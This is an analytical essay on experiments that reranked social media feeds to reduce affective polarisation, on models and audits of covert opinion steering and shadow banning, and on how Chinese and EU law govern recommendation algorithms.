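Persuasion here means manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering, stereotyping and scapegoating, and toxicity covers insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Suppose a well-argued but insulting post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.2 for persuasion and 0.8 for toxicity, while a bland post scores 0.3 for bridging and 0 for the other two. The first rule ranks the insulting post higher, but the second ranks the bland post higher, with a score of 0.3 against 0.1.

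*Diverse Approval* comes closest to *bridging-based ranking*, which promotes items that win approval from people who usually disagree. X uses the same idea to decide which user-written corrections to display under posts. *Diverse Approval* replaced every civic post in the feed (any post about a political or social issue) with another civic post. The researchers collected the replacements from news outlets with little political slant, civil society groups, state governors, members of Congress and similar sources.

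To enter the feed, a post had to appeal to both parties. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find each post, and did the same for an average Democrat. Only posts rated at least 3 for both were eligible, and the rule favoured those whose lower rating was highest. A post rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans was therefore excluded, even though its average was higher than that of an eligible post rated 3 for both. If civic posts made up less than 15% of a list, the rule added more.

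The model predicted all of this approval. No actual Republicans or Democrats voted on the posts, and the researchers did not systematically check its ratings against real people's.

*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict expectations about the parties, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat. It also used posts in which a source the user usually agreed with took a position the user did not share, or a source the user usually disagreed with took one the user did share. *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets, matched to the topics in each person's feed, until they made up as much as 15% of the feed. A quarter of the stories came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

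None of these rules is feedback control in the sense of the earlier models, because they measured posts and did not adjust what a person saw in response to that person becoming more or less hostile.

### What changed

The main outcome was an index that combines the thermometer gap with a similar gap in how comfortable people are having friends from each party. It fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group, a statistically significant change at the 5% level. The thermometer gap alone fell by 1.5 degrees, which is not statistically significant because the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3 degrees to a very small rise. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a 1.5-degree fall would reverse about two and a half years of that rise.

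Roughly half of the change came from people liking their own party less, and the other half from people liking the opposing party more. Neither half is statistically significant on its own. In an index based on the gap between the two feelings, both changes count equally as improvement, although someone who likes both parties less has not become friendlier toward either.

The rules differed considerably in their estimated effects. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations, the last two are in minutes a day, and a dagger marks significance at the 5% level:

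| Rule | Affective polarisation | Good experiences | Time on X | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.48† | −0.37† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51† | +0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.36† | −0.46† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.19 | −0.38† |

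Only two rules reduced polarisation significantly on their own. If a rule had no effect, a result as strong as either of these would arise by chance about 1% of the time, which is roughly the threshold needed when testing five rules. Stray concedes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the trial was too small to tell the rules apart, so the ranking in the table could easily be due to chance.

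Still, these figures don't fully support the abstract's conclusion that "bridging content" can improve social outcomes. Neither rule that relied on bridging alone had a significant effect. Of the two successful rules, one also pushed hostile posts down and the other added balanced news. Diverse Approval, the purest case of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect of the five and cut time on X by about a sixth.

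Participants reported fewer good experiences on the sites. They answered four questions about each site, including whether they had recently learned something useful there or seen something bad for the world, and the combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations. This result is statistically stronger than the fall in polarisation, because it would remain significant after a strict correction for the trial's ten primary outcomes, while the fall in polarisation would not. However, all five rules moved polarisation in the same direction, which would be less likely if none of them worked.

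General trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

### Pooling, dropouts and ten minutes a day

The researchers had committed in advance to pooling all five rules. Pooling gives the trial more statistical power, but no platform would run the average of five feeds. For polarisation, at least, the pooled figure is a fair summary, since the simple average of the five estimates is −0.026.

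The pooled result for the five rules overstates the increase in time spent on X. It shows people spending 0.32 minutes a day more on X, 0.37 less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, which is almost identical to the result for the two reordering rules alone. The likely cause is the method, which compares people on the same date and at the same number of days into the treatment. The control group's count starts when the first two rules began, a month before the other three, so the later rules have few matching controls. A plain average of the five rules gives an increase of 0.13 minutes a day on X, or eight seconds. Four of the rules did raise time on X, so a less hostile feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform.

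Many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed the first survey. About 53% of those answered at least one later survey, and 3,739 people answered the last one. The dropout probably did not bias the comparison. Nobody's feed changed during their first two weeks, so the rules cannot have affected who lasted one week. People under each rule also completed later surveys at rates within about two percentage points of the control group's.

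The sample is the bigger limitation. Recruiters screened over 250,000 people to find those who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer and would let researchers record what they saw. About 62% of the participants leaned Democratic.

Even these people saw little of the redesigned feeds. The extension recorded only about ten minutes a day across the three sites, while over half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. It did not work on phones, where most of that use takes place. The surveys also covered less than six months of treatment, because the last one closed on 20 January 2025, four and a half months after the first two rules started and three and a half months after the others.

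Stray expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a feed, because it would reach phones, less hostile users would share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would adapt to its ranking. The point about phones is hard to dispute, but politicians and journalists may learn to satisfy a classifier without becoming any less divisive.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The best evidence that hostile posts themselves matter comes from a shorter experiment on X, which Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They ran it with 1,256 people in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published it the following year. The experiment lasted ten days, starting with a three-day baseline with no changes.

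Their extension used a language model to check each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. It classified a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. These made up about 11% of what participants saw. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team moved posts instead of removing them because of concerns about censorship.

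| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, a day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger, measured in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The effect reverses when the treatment does, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone. The sizes are odd, though, because removing nearly all hostile posts changed exposure four times as much as adding more did, but changed warmth by about the same amount. The intervals are wide enough that the true effects could still be proportional to exposure. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, and nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasts.

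Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. Hostile political posts had attracted no more engagement than milder political posts, which may be why moving them had so little effect on these measures.

Stray's team compares its 1.5 degrees with Piccardi's 2.1 and sees the beginnings of a replicable result. But Piccardi's figure measures only warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 degrees also include cooling toward one's own. If half of that change was cooling, the comparable figure is about 0.7 degrees, a third of Piccardi's. The time participants spent on X could explain the gap. Piccardi's participants had agreed to use X every day in the browser and had it open for an average of 44 minutes a day, compared with about three in the longer trial. When Stray's team excluded everyone who had used X before the treatment, the estimated fall in polarisation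 shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. This would be expected if most of the effect came from X, but the remaining sample is too small to be sure.

In a third trial, William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). The engagement-driven feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, though their own posting did not change significantly. The third feed made toxic posts and the most prolific posters less prominent. Its users saw less outrage than those with the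 engagement-driven feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more.

Brady's team called the third feed "diversified extremity", but according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, it did not select a range of political opinions and only gave less weight to the accounts that engagement-driven feeds amplify. Users had a better experience with it. In Stray's trial, by contrast, the two rules that significantly worsened people's experience both inserted political or news posts from accounts they did not follow.

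People can now choose such a feed for themselves. Stray and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, have built MySky, a feed on Bluesky that lets users adjust how it ranks posts. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents it as an outgrowth of the Challenge. One of MySky's criteria is whether a post seems constructive, and even angry disagreement can be. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reported that more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026. Because those people chose the feed, their attitudes cannot show how it would affect everyone else.

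### Is the filter bubble the problem?

All of these trials targeted the tone or source of posts. Many of the simulated feeds are instead based on the assumption that people mainly see posts from their own side and would move closer together if they saw more from the other.

The first half of that diagnosis is partly right. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, who worked with Meta's data for a 2023 paper in *Nature*, found that politically like-minded friends, pages and groups supplied about half of what the median American adult saw on Facebook in 2020. Sources from the other side supplied about 15%, and sources that were neither supplied the rest. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, so a minority was in something like a bubble. Little of the content in that bubble was political, because political content and news were a small fraction of what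 people saw. Many people on X also see little political content. Among those Piccardi and colleagues screened, half had feeds in which no more than 12% of posts were political.

In an experiment with more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. The treated users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not measurably change on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarisation and how extreme their ideology was.

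Stray thinks the later trial's results differed because Meta's experiments showed people more content from the other party, whereas the Challenge showed them more *bridging* content. That explanation fits poorly with the weak results of the two pure bridging rules. The results may not conflict at all, since Meta's experiments could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that social media is a primary cause of polarisation as one of three common misperceptions. Ceren Budak is also one of the researchers behind the Challenge, so researchers can evidently work on better feeds without believing that feeds caused the problem.

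Exposure to opposing views can even move people further from them. In 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, though the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

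Later experiments suggest that this backfire is not the usual response. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence against their views in three survey experiments and found no backfire. When Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, their hostility toward the other party fell slightly, by 0.96 degrees according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

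Bail's and Levy's experiments conflict less than Piccardi and colleagues suggest by citing them as opposite results on polarisation. Bail measured positions on policy, while Levy found an improvement in feelings about the parties but no effect on political opinions. The experiments also used different messengers, and people may react differently to a view from a partisan politician than to the same view from a newspaper.

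These findings fit the models poorly. In De Pasquale and colleagues' simulated feed, each post a person sees moves their opinion a fraction *a* of the way toward it. Describing Bail's Republicans would require a negative *a*, and describing the people in Levy's and Nyhan's experiments would require a value close to zero. If a controller designed for *a* = 0.1 mixed in opposing posts to pull two camps together, it might do nothing or drive them slightly further apart.

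### Hostility and the range of opinion

A feed that makes people less hostile without changing their opinions does no harm to opinion diversity. Stray's team says this is its aim, and that it wants to make conflict constructive without eliminating it or enforcing consensus. Levy found this combination of effects. We don't yet know whether the redesigned feeds achieve it, because neither the Challenge nor Piccardi's experiment measured political opinions as an outcome. This is a serious gap, because measuring only hostility in Gauthier and colleagues' X experiment would have missed the shift in opinions.

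In the Challenge's first survey, participants gave their positions on nine issues, such as immigration, abortion and climate change, so that Challenging Stereotypes could choose posts for them. Repeating those questions at the end would have shown whether their opinions had moved, and whether they had moved closer together.

The effect on exposure diversity is also uncertain. All three rules that added posts favoured the political middle. Add News took half its stories from moderate outlets, and Challenging Stereotypes excluded posts with a strongly partisan slant at either end. Under Diverse Approval, a socialist or libertarian argument could not enter the feed if the model predicted that the average Democrat and the average Republican would both dislike it. Someone whose feed had been entirely one-sided may well have seen a wider range of views under these rules, but someone who already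 followed people from across the spectrum could have lost the views at either end, since two of the rules deleted political posts to make room.

The extension recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw, enough to find out which happened more often. Stray's team had not yet analysed the text of those posts and comments when it announced the results.

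## Covert steering and the objections to central control

The participants in those trials had agreed to let researchers change their feeds. In 2012, however, Facebook altered the emotional content of many users' feeds for a week without telling them, and people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer themselves. Bolzern, Colaneri and De Nicolao (2017), in *Opinion influence and evolution in social networks*, suggest that a platform could shift opinions in a similar way. Their model and two others show how far such steering might go and why outsiders would struggle to notice it.

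### Damping both sides, or only one

In the model by Bolzern and colleagues, each person holds one of two opinions. People sometimes change their minds spontaneously. They also copy their neighbours, switching to an opinion at a rate of λ times the share of neighbours who hold it. The platform sets λ for each opinion by showing more or fewer posts that express it.

If λ is the same for both opinions, its size doesn't affect the average share of people holding each one. It does affect how much that share fluctuates. When everyone is connected to everyone, the variance of the share is

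V = (p(1 − p)/N) × [1 + λ(N − 1) / (λ + r(N − 1))],

where p is the average share, N is the number of people and r is the sum of the two rates of spontaneous change. Take 100 people, an average of 55% for the leading party, and r = 2. With λ = 10, the trailing party is ahead about 32% of the time. With λ = 2, this falls to about 22%. A platform that showed fewer political posts from both sides during a campaign would therefore help whichever party was leading, which is the conclusion that Bolzern and colleagues draw.

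The effect depends on the network. In a fully connected population of a million, the share would fluctuate by only about 0.1 percentage points even with λ = 10, so the trailing party would have almost no chance whatever the platform did. The share fluctuates widely again when a few people connect everyone else. In a simulated network of 100 people, with 99 linked only to one central person, the variance was about ten times as high as in a fully connected network.

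Uneven tuning is much more powerful. If people change their minds spontaneously at a rate of 1 in each direction and λ is 20 for both opinions, each opinion has an average share of 50%. Lowering one λ to 16 reduces that opinion's share to about 19% in a large, fully connected population. This is partly because people here copy others far more often than they change their minds spontaneously. If both λs start at 2, the same 20% cut, to 1.6, reduces the share only to 45%.

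### Two posts in twenty

Perra and Rocha (2018), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation*, simulated 100,000 users choosing between two opinions. Each user saw a timeline of 20 friends' posts, then adopted an opinion with a probability equal to the share of posts supporting it.

The platform then replaced two of the 20 posts, chosen at random, with posts supporting A. Opinion A started with 20% of users, usually gained a majority within 150 time steps, and had almost all users by step 500. This happened on every type of network tested, however the feed sorted the other posts.

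If timelines otherwise reflect the whole population, the result follows because each round of updates multiplies the opposing opinion's share by 0.9. That share falls from 80% to below half after five rounds. Nothing in the model raises it again, because the inserted posts act as zealots for the target opinion and the opposing opinion has no zealots.

Perra and Rocha acknowledge that real people resist change. If people in the simulation return to their original opinion in one update out of ten, opinion A levels off at 58%. If they do so in half of their updates, it reaches only 27%. The simulation shows that a small, constant bias can add up when people have no lasting convictions, but not that two posts in twenty would reverse a real majority.

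### Hiding posts without seeming to take sides

*Shadow banning* means limiting who sees a user's posts without telling that user. In *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, Chen and Zaman (2024) ask what a platform could achieve by hiding a person's posts from only some followers. In their model, opinions run from 0 to 1, people respond only to posts within 0.1 of their own opinion, and each such post moves them 0.3% of the way toward the opinion it expresses.

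They simulated a year on two networks of 30,000 Twitter users each, with real links and with opinions inferred from tweets. One network had discussed the 2016 US election and the other the Gilets Jaunes protests in France. The platform could hide at most 5% of posts on an average link, and recalculated every day which ones to hide. Compared with no shadow banning, the results were:

| Aim | US election | Gilets Jaunes |
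|---|---|---|
| Raise the average opinion | +9% | +12% |
| Lower the variance | −7% | −23% |
| Raise the variance | +40% | +60% |

Hiding posts cannot move anyone beyond the most extreme opinion already in the network, and the same limit applies to controllers that only change links. The simulated platform plans with the same equations that govern its users, which is an unrealistic advantage because real platforms have no model of opinion that accurate.

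More troubling, a platform can steer opinion without appearing to favor the side it promotes. Chen and Zaman simulated a platform trying to move opinion toward Donald Trump and counted the accounts with at least one hidden post. At the start of the simulation, the rates for Republicans and Democrats were almost identical. When the aim was to promote the Gilets Jaunes, the movement's supporters were nearly three times as likely to be shadow banned as its opponents.

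A line of 11 people with evenly spaced opinions from 0 to 1 shows how this can happen. Each person hears only the neighbours on either side. To raise the average, the platform hides each person's posts from the neighbour above, whose opinion they would pull down. Ten of the 11 people then have hidden posts, including four of the five in the upper half. Someone who counts the affected accounts might think the platform treats both sides harshly, but someone who examines the hidden links can see the bias, because all ten would have pulled the reader's opinion down.

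Chen and Zaman therefore recommend measuring which way hidden posts would have shifted readers' opinions. A low overall rate of hiding does not rule out steering, since in their simulations raising the rate above 10% added almost nothing to the effect.

### What an outside audit can find

The recommended measure requires knowing who follows whom, what both people think, and which posts the platform withheld. Only the platform has all of this information. Outsiders running *algorithmic audits* usually have to infer a feed's rules from its behaviour. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, describes the usual procedure, in which auditors choose a question, design user profiles to test it, have bots or people act out those profiles, and record what the platform shows each profile.

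Reading the code would be more direct, but few auditors can. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines the part of the code that is available and lists what it could not determine without access to X's engineers or undisclosed settings.

Claims of shadow banning have also been hard to test statistically. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) collected data on millions of Twitter users while platforms denied the practice. It compared two explanations for the pattern of bans and modelled bans as an epidemic spreading between users who interact.

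*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) shows how easily such a test can go wrong. The researchers recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for almost four weeks. When they treated each hourly count as a separate observation, TikTok appeared to suppress one side, with a probability of less than one in 10¹⁴⁰ that chance alone would produce such a gap. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead.

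The hourly counts for one video are nearly copies of each other, so half a million of them contain much less information than half a million independent counts would. Ibrahim and Girmay showed this by assigning accounts to sides at random. The hourly test still gave a significant difference 95% of the time, while the account-level test did so about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their politics. On Israel and Palestine, for example, the pro-Palestinian accounts were larger and posted mostly in Arabic.

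This doesn't show that TikTok treated both sides equally, because with so few accounts the audit could rule out only large differences, roughly those in which an account on one side would reach more people per follower than an account on the other in three out of four pairings. The audit would probably also miss the kind of steering Chen and Zaman describe, because hiding selected links on both sides might leave each side's total reach about the same. Ibrahim and Girmay advise auditors to choose their analysis in advance, adjust for account size, language and the age of posts, and report how small an effect they could have detected. Auditors would need the platform's own logs to distinguish demotion by the platform from lack of interest among viewers.

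### Who may choose the target?

Nobody elected a platform's owner to decide what the public should think, and an engineer or official who set the target would have no better claim. The main defence of steering is that a feed has to show posts in some order and any order affects opinion, so refusing to choose a target leaves the outcome to whatever attracts clicks.

Perra and Rocha's simulations without inserted posts partly support this defence. Showing people posts that matched their current opinion reduced a 20% minority to 6–9%. Random and time-ordered feeds left the minority at 20%, so in this model some feeds preserve the overall balance. But in networks where people's friends also know each other, like-minded groups formed even under those feeds. Neighbourhoods that agreed on the minority opinion became about a hundred times as common as at the start.

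A chronological feed gives someone who posts ten times a day ten times as much space as someone who posts once. On X, it also preserved the algorithm's influence, because it showed posts from accounts people had started following under the algorithm. So every feed probably has some effect on opinion.

A feed can affect opinion without pursuing a target. A chronological feed, for example, doesn't respond when people change their minds. A feedback controller treats any move away from its target as an error and corrects it, even when the person has thought the issue over. With integral control, it pushes harder the longer the person holds out. If every feed steers opinion, that is a good reason to hold platforms accountable for the effects of their feeds, but it doesn't entitle anyone to choose an opinion and keep pressing it on people who have rejected it.

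### Is diversity a neutral target?

A platform that aimed for diversity of opinion instead of a particular view would still have to define diversity, and each definition favours somebody. Aiming for an even split between two views would raise support for a view held by 1% of people to 50%, while preserving the present distribution would protect whichever side is ahead.

Maximising variance is worse. On the US election network, Chen and Zaman's platform did this by moving opinions away from the centre. On the Gilets Jaunes network, the final distribution was nearly the same as when the platform was promoting the movement. A platform could therefore say it was maximising diversity and produce almost the same opinions as one that had taken a side.

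Aiming for exposure diversity is less intrusive, because the feed doesn't push harder when people read an opposing post and keep their opinion. Someone must still decide which viewpoints deserve a guaranteed share, and whether a claim that contradicts the evidence counts as one of them. Perra and Rocha point out that the best feed depends on one's definition of democracy. A mixed feed helps if democracy requires citizens to weigh opposing arguments, but it looks like interference if democracy requires letting them choose their own sources.

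A diversity target imposes a view about how public debate should work, but it is easier to justify than a target opinion, because people on both sides of an issue can accept rules for a debate without agreeing on who should win it.

### Reasons, surveillance and mistakes

Covert steering can mislead people even when every post they see is genuine. Suppose Ben follows ten people, five on each side of an issue, and the platform hides three from one side. Ben sees a five-to-two majority, so he may reason well and still be wrong about what the people he follows think. He can't allow for a selection he doesn't know about, as he could for a newspaper's known leanings. This is one reply to the defence that newspapers, friends and chance always select what people see.

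Steering also concentrates what Natali Helberger calls *opinion power*. Royer (2020) explains in *The Political Power of Platforms* that Helberger takes the term from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which uses it to mean the media's ability to influence how individuals and the public form opinions. The danger is that one voice will dominate public debate.

A serious argument for letting a central operator act anyway is that a platform that can amplify incitement can also suppress it quickly. Royer describes how Facebook's algorithms sped up the spread of hatred during the genocide against the Rohingya in Myanmar. But Helberger worries that laws which fine platforms for failing to police speech also confirm their right to govern it. A platform could be given an emergency power to remove incitement without a general power to set opinion targets, but it would still have the tools for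 both.

A controller also has to measure opinions, and a record of what everyone thinks is dangerous in itself. Identical pushes, the random nudge and structured controllers need less individual data, but selective shadow banning needs an estimate of every user's opinion. The best test for detecting it needs the same estimates, so an auditor would have to see the same sensitive data as the platform.

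Mistakes are another reason to avoid a single controller, because a biased measure of opinion shifts the whole population. If ten platforms of equal influence each make independent errors of typically 0.1, the errors partly cancel and their average is typically about 0.03. This advantage disappears if all ten buy the same software for classifying posts.

People may also notice the steering and resist it. In *Controllability of Social Networks and the Strategic Use of Random Information*, Cremonini and Casamassima (2018) regard this as the basic difference between controlling a society and controlling other complex systems, because people judge the controls. Chen and Zaman expect users who discover shadow banning to lose trust and perhaps leave.

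If people resist being steered, a feedback rule can move their opinion away from the target. Suppose a group's opinion is 0.4, the target is 0.7, and the controller pushes by half the gap. If people move in the opposite direction by half the size of the push, the group goes to 0.325. The gap has grown by a quarter, so the next push is larger and the group moves away faster. Experiments suggest that people do not usually react this way to opposing views, but those experiments did not test how people react when they learn that a platform has been steering them. A controller that checked whether its pushes were working could stop, if its operator wanted it to.

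### What control researchers say about the ethics

Many papers that design opinion controllers discuss ethics briefly or not at all. Bolzern and colleagues end theirs by proposing research on feedback that drives collective opinion to a target. They admit that central control "may evoke worrisome scenarios" but say it could also break filter bubbles and expose people to more perspectives. Whether it would do so depends on who operates the controller, which their model does not specify.

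Estrada and colleagues address misuse more directly, saying that misogynistic influencers and their followers would be interested in the best way to steer a population, and that manipulation on social media disproportionately harms women. They defend studying deception as a way to protect people from it, but urge other researchers to work on breaking these strategies. One group has already studied how to stop someone from bringing a population to consensus. Estrada and colleagues also suspect that direct control works less well in practice than in models.

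In *A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread*, DeBuse and Warnick (2024) argue that the discussion has become urgent because generative AI makes opinion controllers easy to deploy. They look for guidance to the Belmont Report on biomedical research and the Menlo Report on information technology, which call for informed consent, benefit to those affected, and justice. They also cite a 2022 statement by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, that people should be able to contest and audit an algorithm's decisions.

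DeBuse and Warnick list these principles but do not apply them to their own controllers. Covert shadow banning clearly violates two of the principles, because people cannot consent to something hidden from them or contest a decision they never learn about. An openly announced controller could, in principle, meet both requirements.

Cremonini and Casamassima propose that a platform show selected people random information on new topics, to widen their interests, and tell everyone it is doing so. They consider this one of the few ways to influence a social network without force or deception. However, their simulations measure interests and knowledge rather than opinions, and random selection isn't fully neutral because someone still decides which topics are included and who receives them.

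### Dividing the power to steer

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, and it helps only if the platform reveals the right facts. A yearly count of shadow-banned accounts by party would have made Chen and Zaman's biased platform look fair. Auditors may not catch the problem either. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the first audit reports that European law required for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It found that the auditors used inconsistent approaches and lacked methods advanced enough to assess complex algorithms.

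Individual consent has a different weakness, which is that users who keep the controller's posts out of their feeds can still be influenced by people who don't. If half the users in Perra and Rocha's model refuse the inserted posts, they still copy friends who accepted the posts, so everyone eventually adopts the promoted opinion, only more slowly.

Letting users choose their own ranking would take the choice of target away from the platform. But many people keep the default, as most participants had before the X experiment, so whoever sets it would still have much of the power. Users may also choose feeds that favor opinions like their own, and sorting posts that way was the only rule that shrank the minority in Perra and Rocha's simulations. User choice respects people's preferences better than the other remedies do, but it doesn't guarantee diversity.

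Helberger's solution is to disperse opinion power and create countervailing powers, so that each platform remains one of many places for debate. Laws against media concentration could help, though they would need new ways to measure a platform's audience. The models suggest that competition between controllers brings its own distortions. If two controllers insert posts for opposite opinions into the same timelines, the long-run share of opinion A in Perra and Rocha's model is

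z_A / (z_A + z_B),

where z_A and z_B are the shares of the timeline that each controller fills. This is the zealot formula again. One post each turns a population split 20–80 into one split 50–50, and three posts against one produce 75–25. Competition therefore keeps both opinions alive, but the controllers' resources determine the balance between them, and the public's original views drop out. When people average opinions instead of copying them, competing controllers tend to pull everyone toward a compromise.

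Donahue, in *Why Platforms Shouldn't be Publicly Controlled*, argues that public control doesn't settle who may choose the target. By his definition, the public controls a platform only if the platform is the way the public prefers it to be. Most people would have little reason to inform themselves, since one person's vote hardly matters, so a small group would have to decide. Its members would need training in a technical subject. Organisers would have to select them carefully so that their interests matched the public's, restrict what they could contribute to keep out prejudice, and shield them from lobbying. Each step makes the group less like the public. Donahue concludes that calling the result "public control" would be deceptive.

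His argument against the name is stronger than his argument against the arrangement itself. He accepts that such a group might act in the public's interest, and a citizens' panel that openly called itself a panel would avoid the deception. The panel could also have a narrower job than choosing opinions, such as approving the rules for exposure or deciding when an emergency justifies demoting posts. The platform would still have some influence over the panel, because the existing feed would have helped form its members' opinions.

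## Chinese and European law on who may shape a feed

China and the European Union both regulate the software that ranks feeds, but they differ on who sets a feed's aims. Chinese rules direct platforms to promote particular values. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves the aims to the platform, but requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the harm their feeds may do. Users can turn off personalisation under both sets of rules, although in China the officially favoured content remains in the feed.

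### Official values as a design requirement

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, which took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 1 of the rules, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), lists promoting "socialist core values" among their purposes, alongside national security, the public interest and people's legal rights.

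Article 6 requires platforms to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy", a Party term for uplifting content. Article 11 requires them to show content that fits these values in prominent places, such as home pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows.

Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society must also register their algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. They have ten working days from launch to tell the CAC what type of algorithm they use and what it is for, and to submit their own assessment of it. The CAC publishes short descriptions of registered algorithms, beginning with a list of 30 in August 2022.

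Article 17 requires platforms to offer users either an option not based on their personal characteristics or an easy way to turn recommendations off. Platforms must also let users choose or delete the tags used to describe them.

Regulators first warn a platform that breaks the rules on registration or user choice, or order it to correct the problem. If the case is serious or the platform does not comply, they can suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to the text published by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The fine is trivial for a large company, but a suspension is not. Breaches of Articles 6 and 11 fall under other laws. The 2022 rules require platforms to promote official values, but Article 12 only encourages them to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar content, with no penalty for ignoring it.

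### The campaign against information cocoons

In November 2024, the same four agencies began ordering platforms to vary their feeds, as part of a campaign that ran until 14 February 2025. Its first target was what Chinese officials call "information cocoons", feeds that keep showing people the same kind of thing. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) lists the other targets, which include rigged trending lists, harm to delivery workers and higher prices for loyal customers.

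The notice required platforms to build a mechanism for preventing cocoons, make recommendations more diverse, and stop using highly similar content to keep people hooked. It also barred them from forcing users to choose interest tags and required them to provide proper "not interested" buttons. *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a law firm's compliance guide by Cai (蔡), lists four things for platforms to check: users' choice of interests, the management of their tags, the results of measures against addiction, and the protection of personal data. None of these checks requires a platform to know how many different views its users see.

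On 22 May 2025 the CAC announced its findings and further measures (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*). By then several platforms had started to change their algorithms. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had added a feature for evaluating content preferences, according to Dou's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (2025). In November 2025 the Internet Society of China, an industry association, published a voluntary standard for managing recommendation algorithms, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), which took effect on 24 December.

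### Variety of topics, not of positions

A state can both set the direction of opinion and require variety if it wants variety in topics rather than in political positions. The examples in Chinese sources suggest that this is what China wants. In *算法推荐带来“信息茧房”*, a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, the person trapped in an information cocoon watches funny videos and celebrity gossip from morning to night. Cai applies the same concern to shopping apps that keep recommending similar products.

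The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced "information cocoon" as a political term in 2006. Liu, Wan and Yu (2024) explain that he was worried about division between parties in a two-party system, and that Chinese researchers then applied the term to information of every kind. By November 2020, a Chinese database held 532 papers on information cocoons, while the international Web of Science held two. For "echo chamber", the usual English term for a group that hears only its own views, the Chinese database held 23 papers in communication research and Web of Science held 118.

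Suppose a user's feed of 20 videos has 18 about celebrities and two about football. The effective number of topics, calculated like the effective number of opinions, is 1.2. The platform then changes the feed to four videos each on celebrities, football, cooking, science and news, raising the number to 5. If all four news videos take the official position, the effective number of political positions is 1. A regulator who counted topics would record a large improvement in exposure diversity, but the user would still see only one side of any political question.

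Requiring this kind of variety can even help the state steer opinion. Someone who watches only celebrity gossip rarely sees political content, so a more varied feed creates room for the official message. The campaign can still be sincere, because endless similar videos can harm people whatever the subject, and European regulators object to them too.

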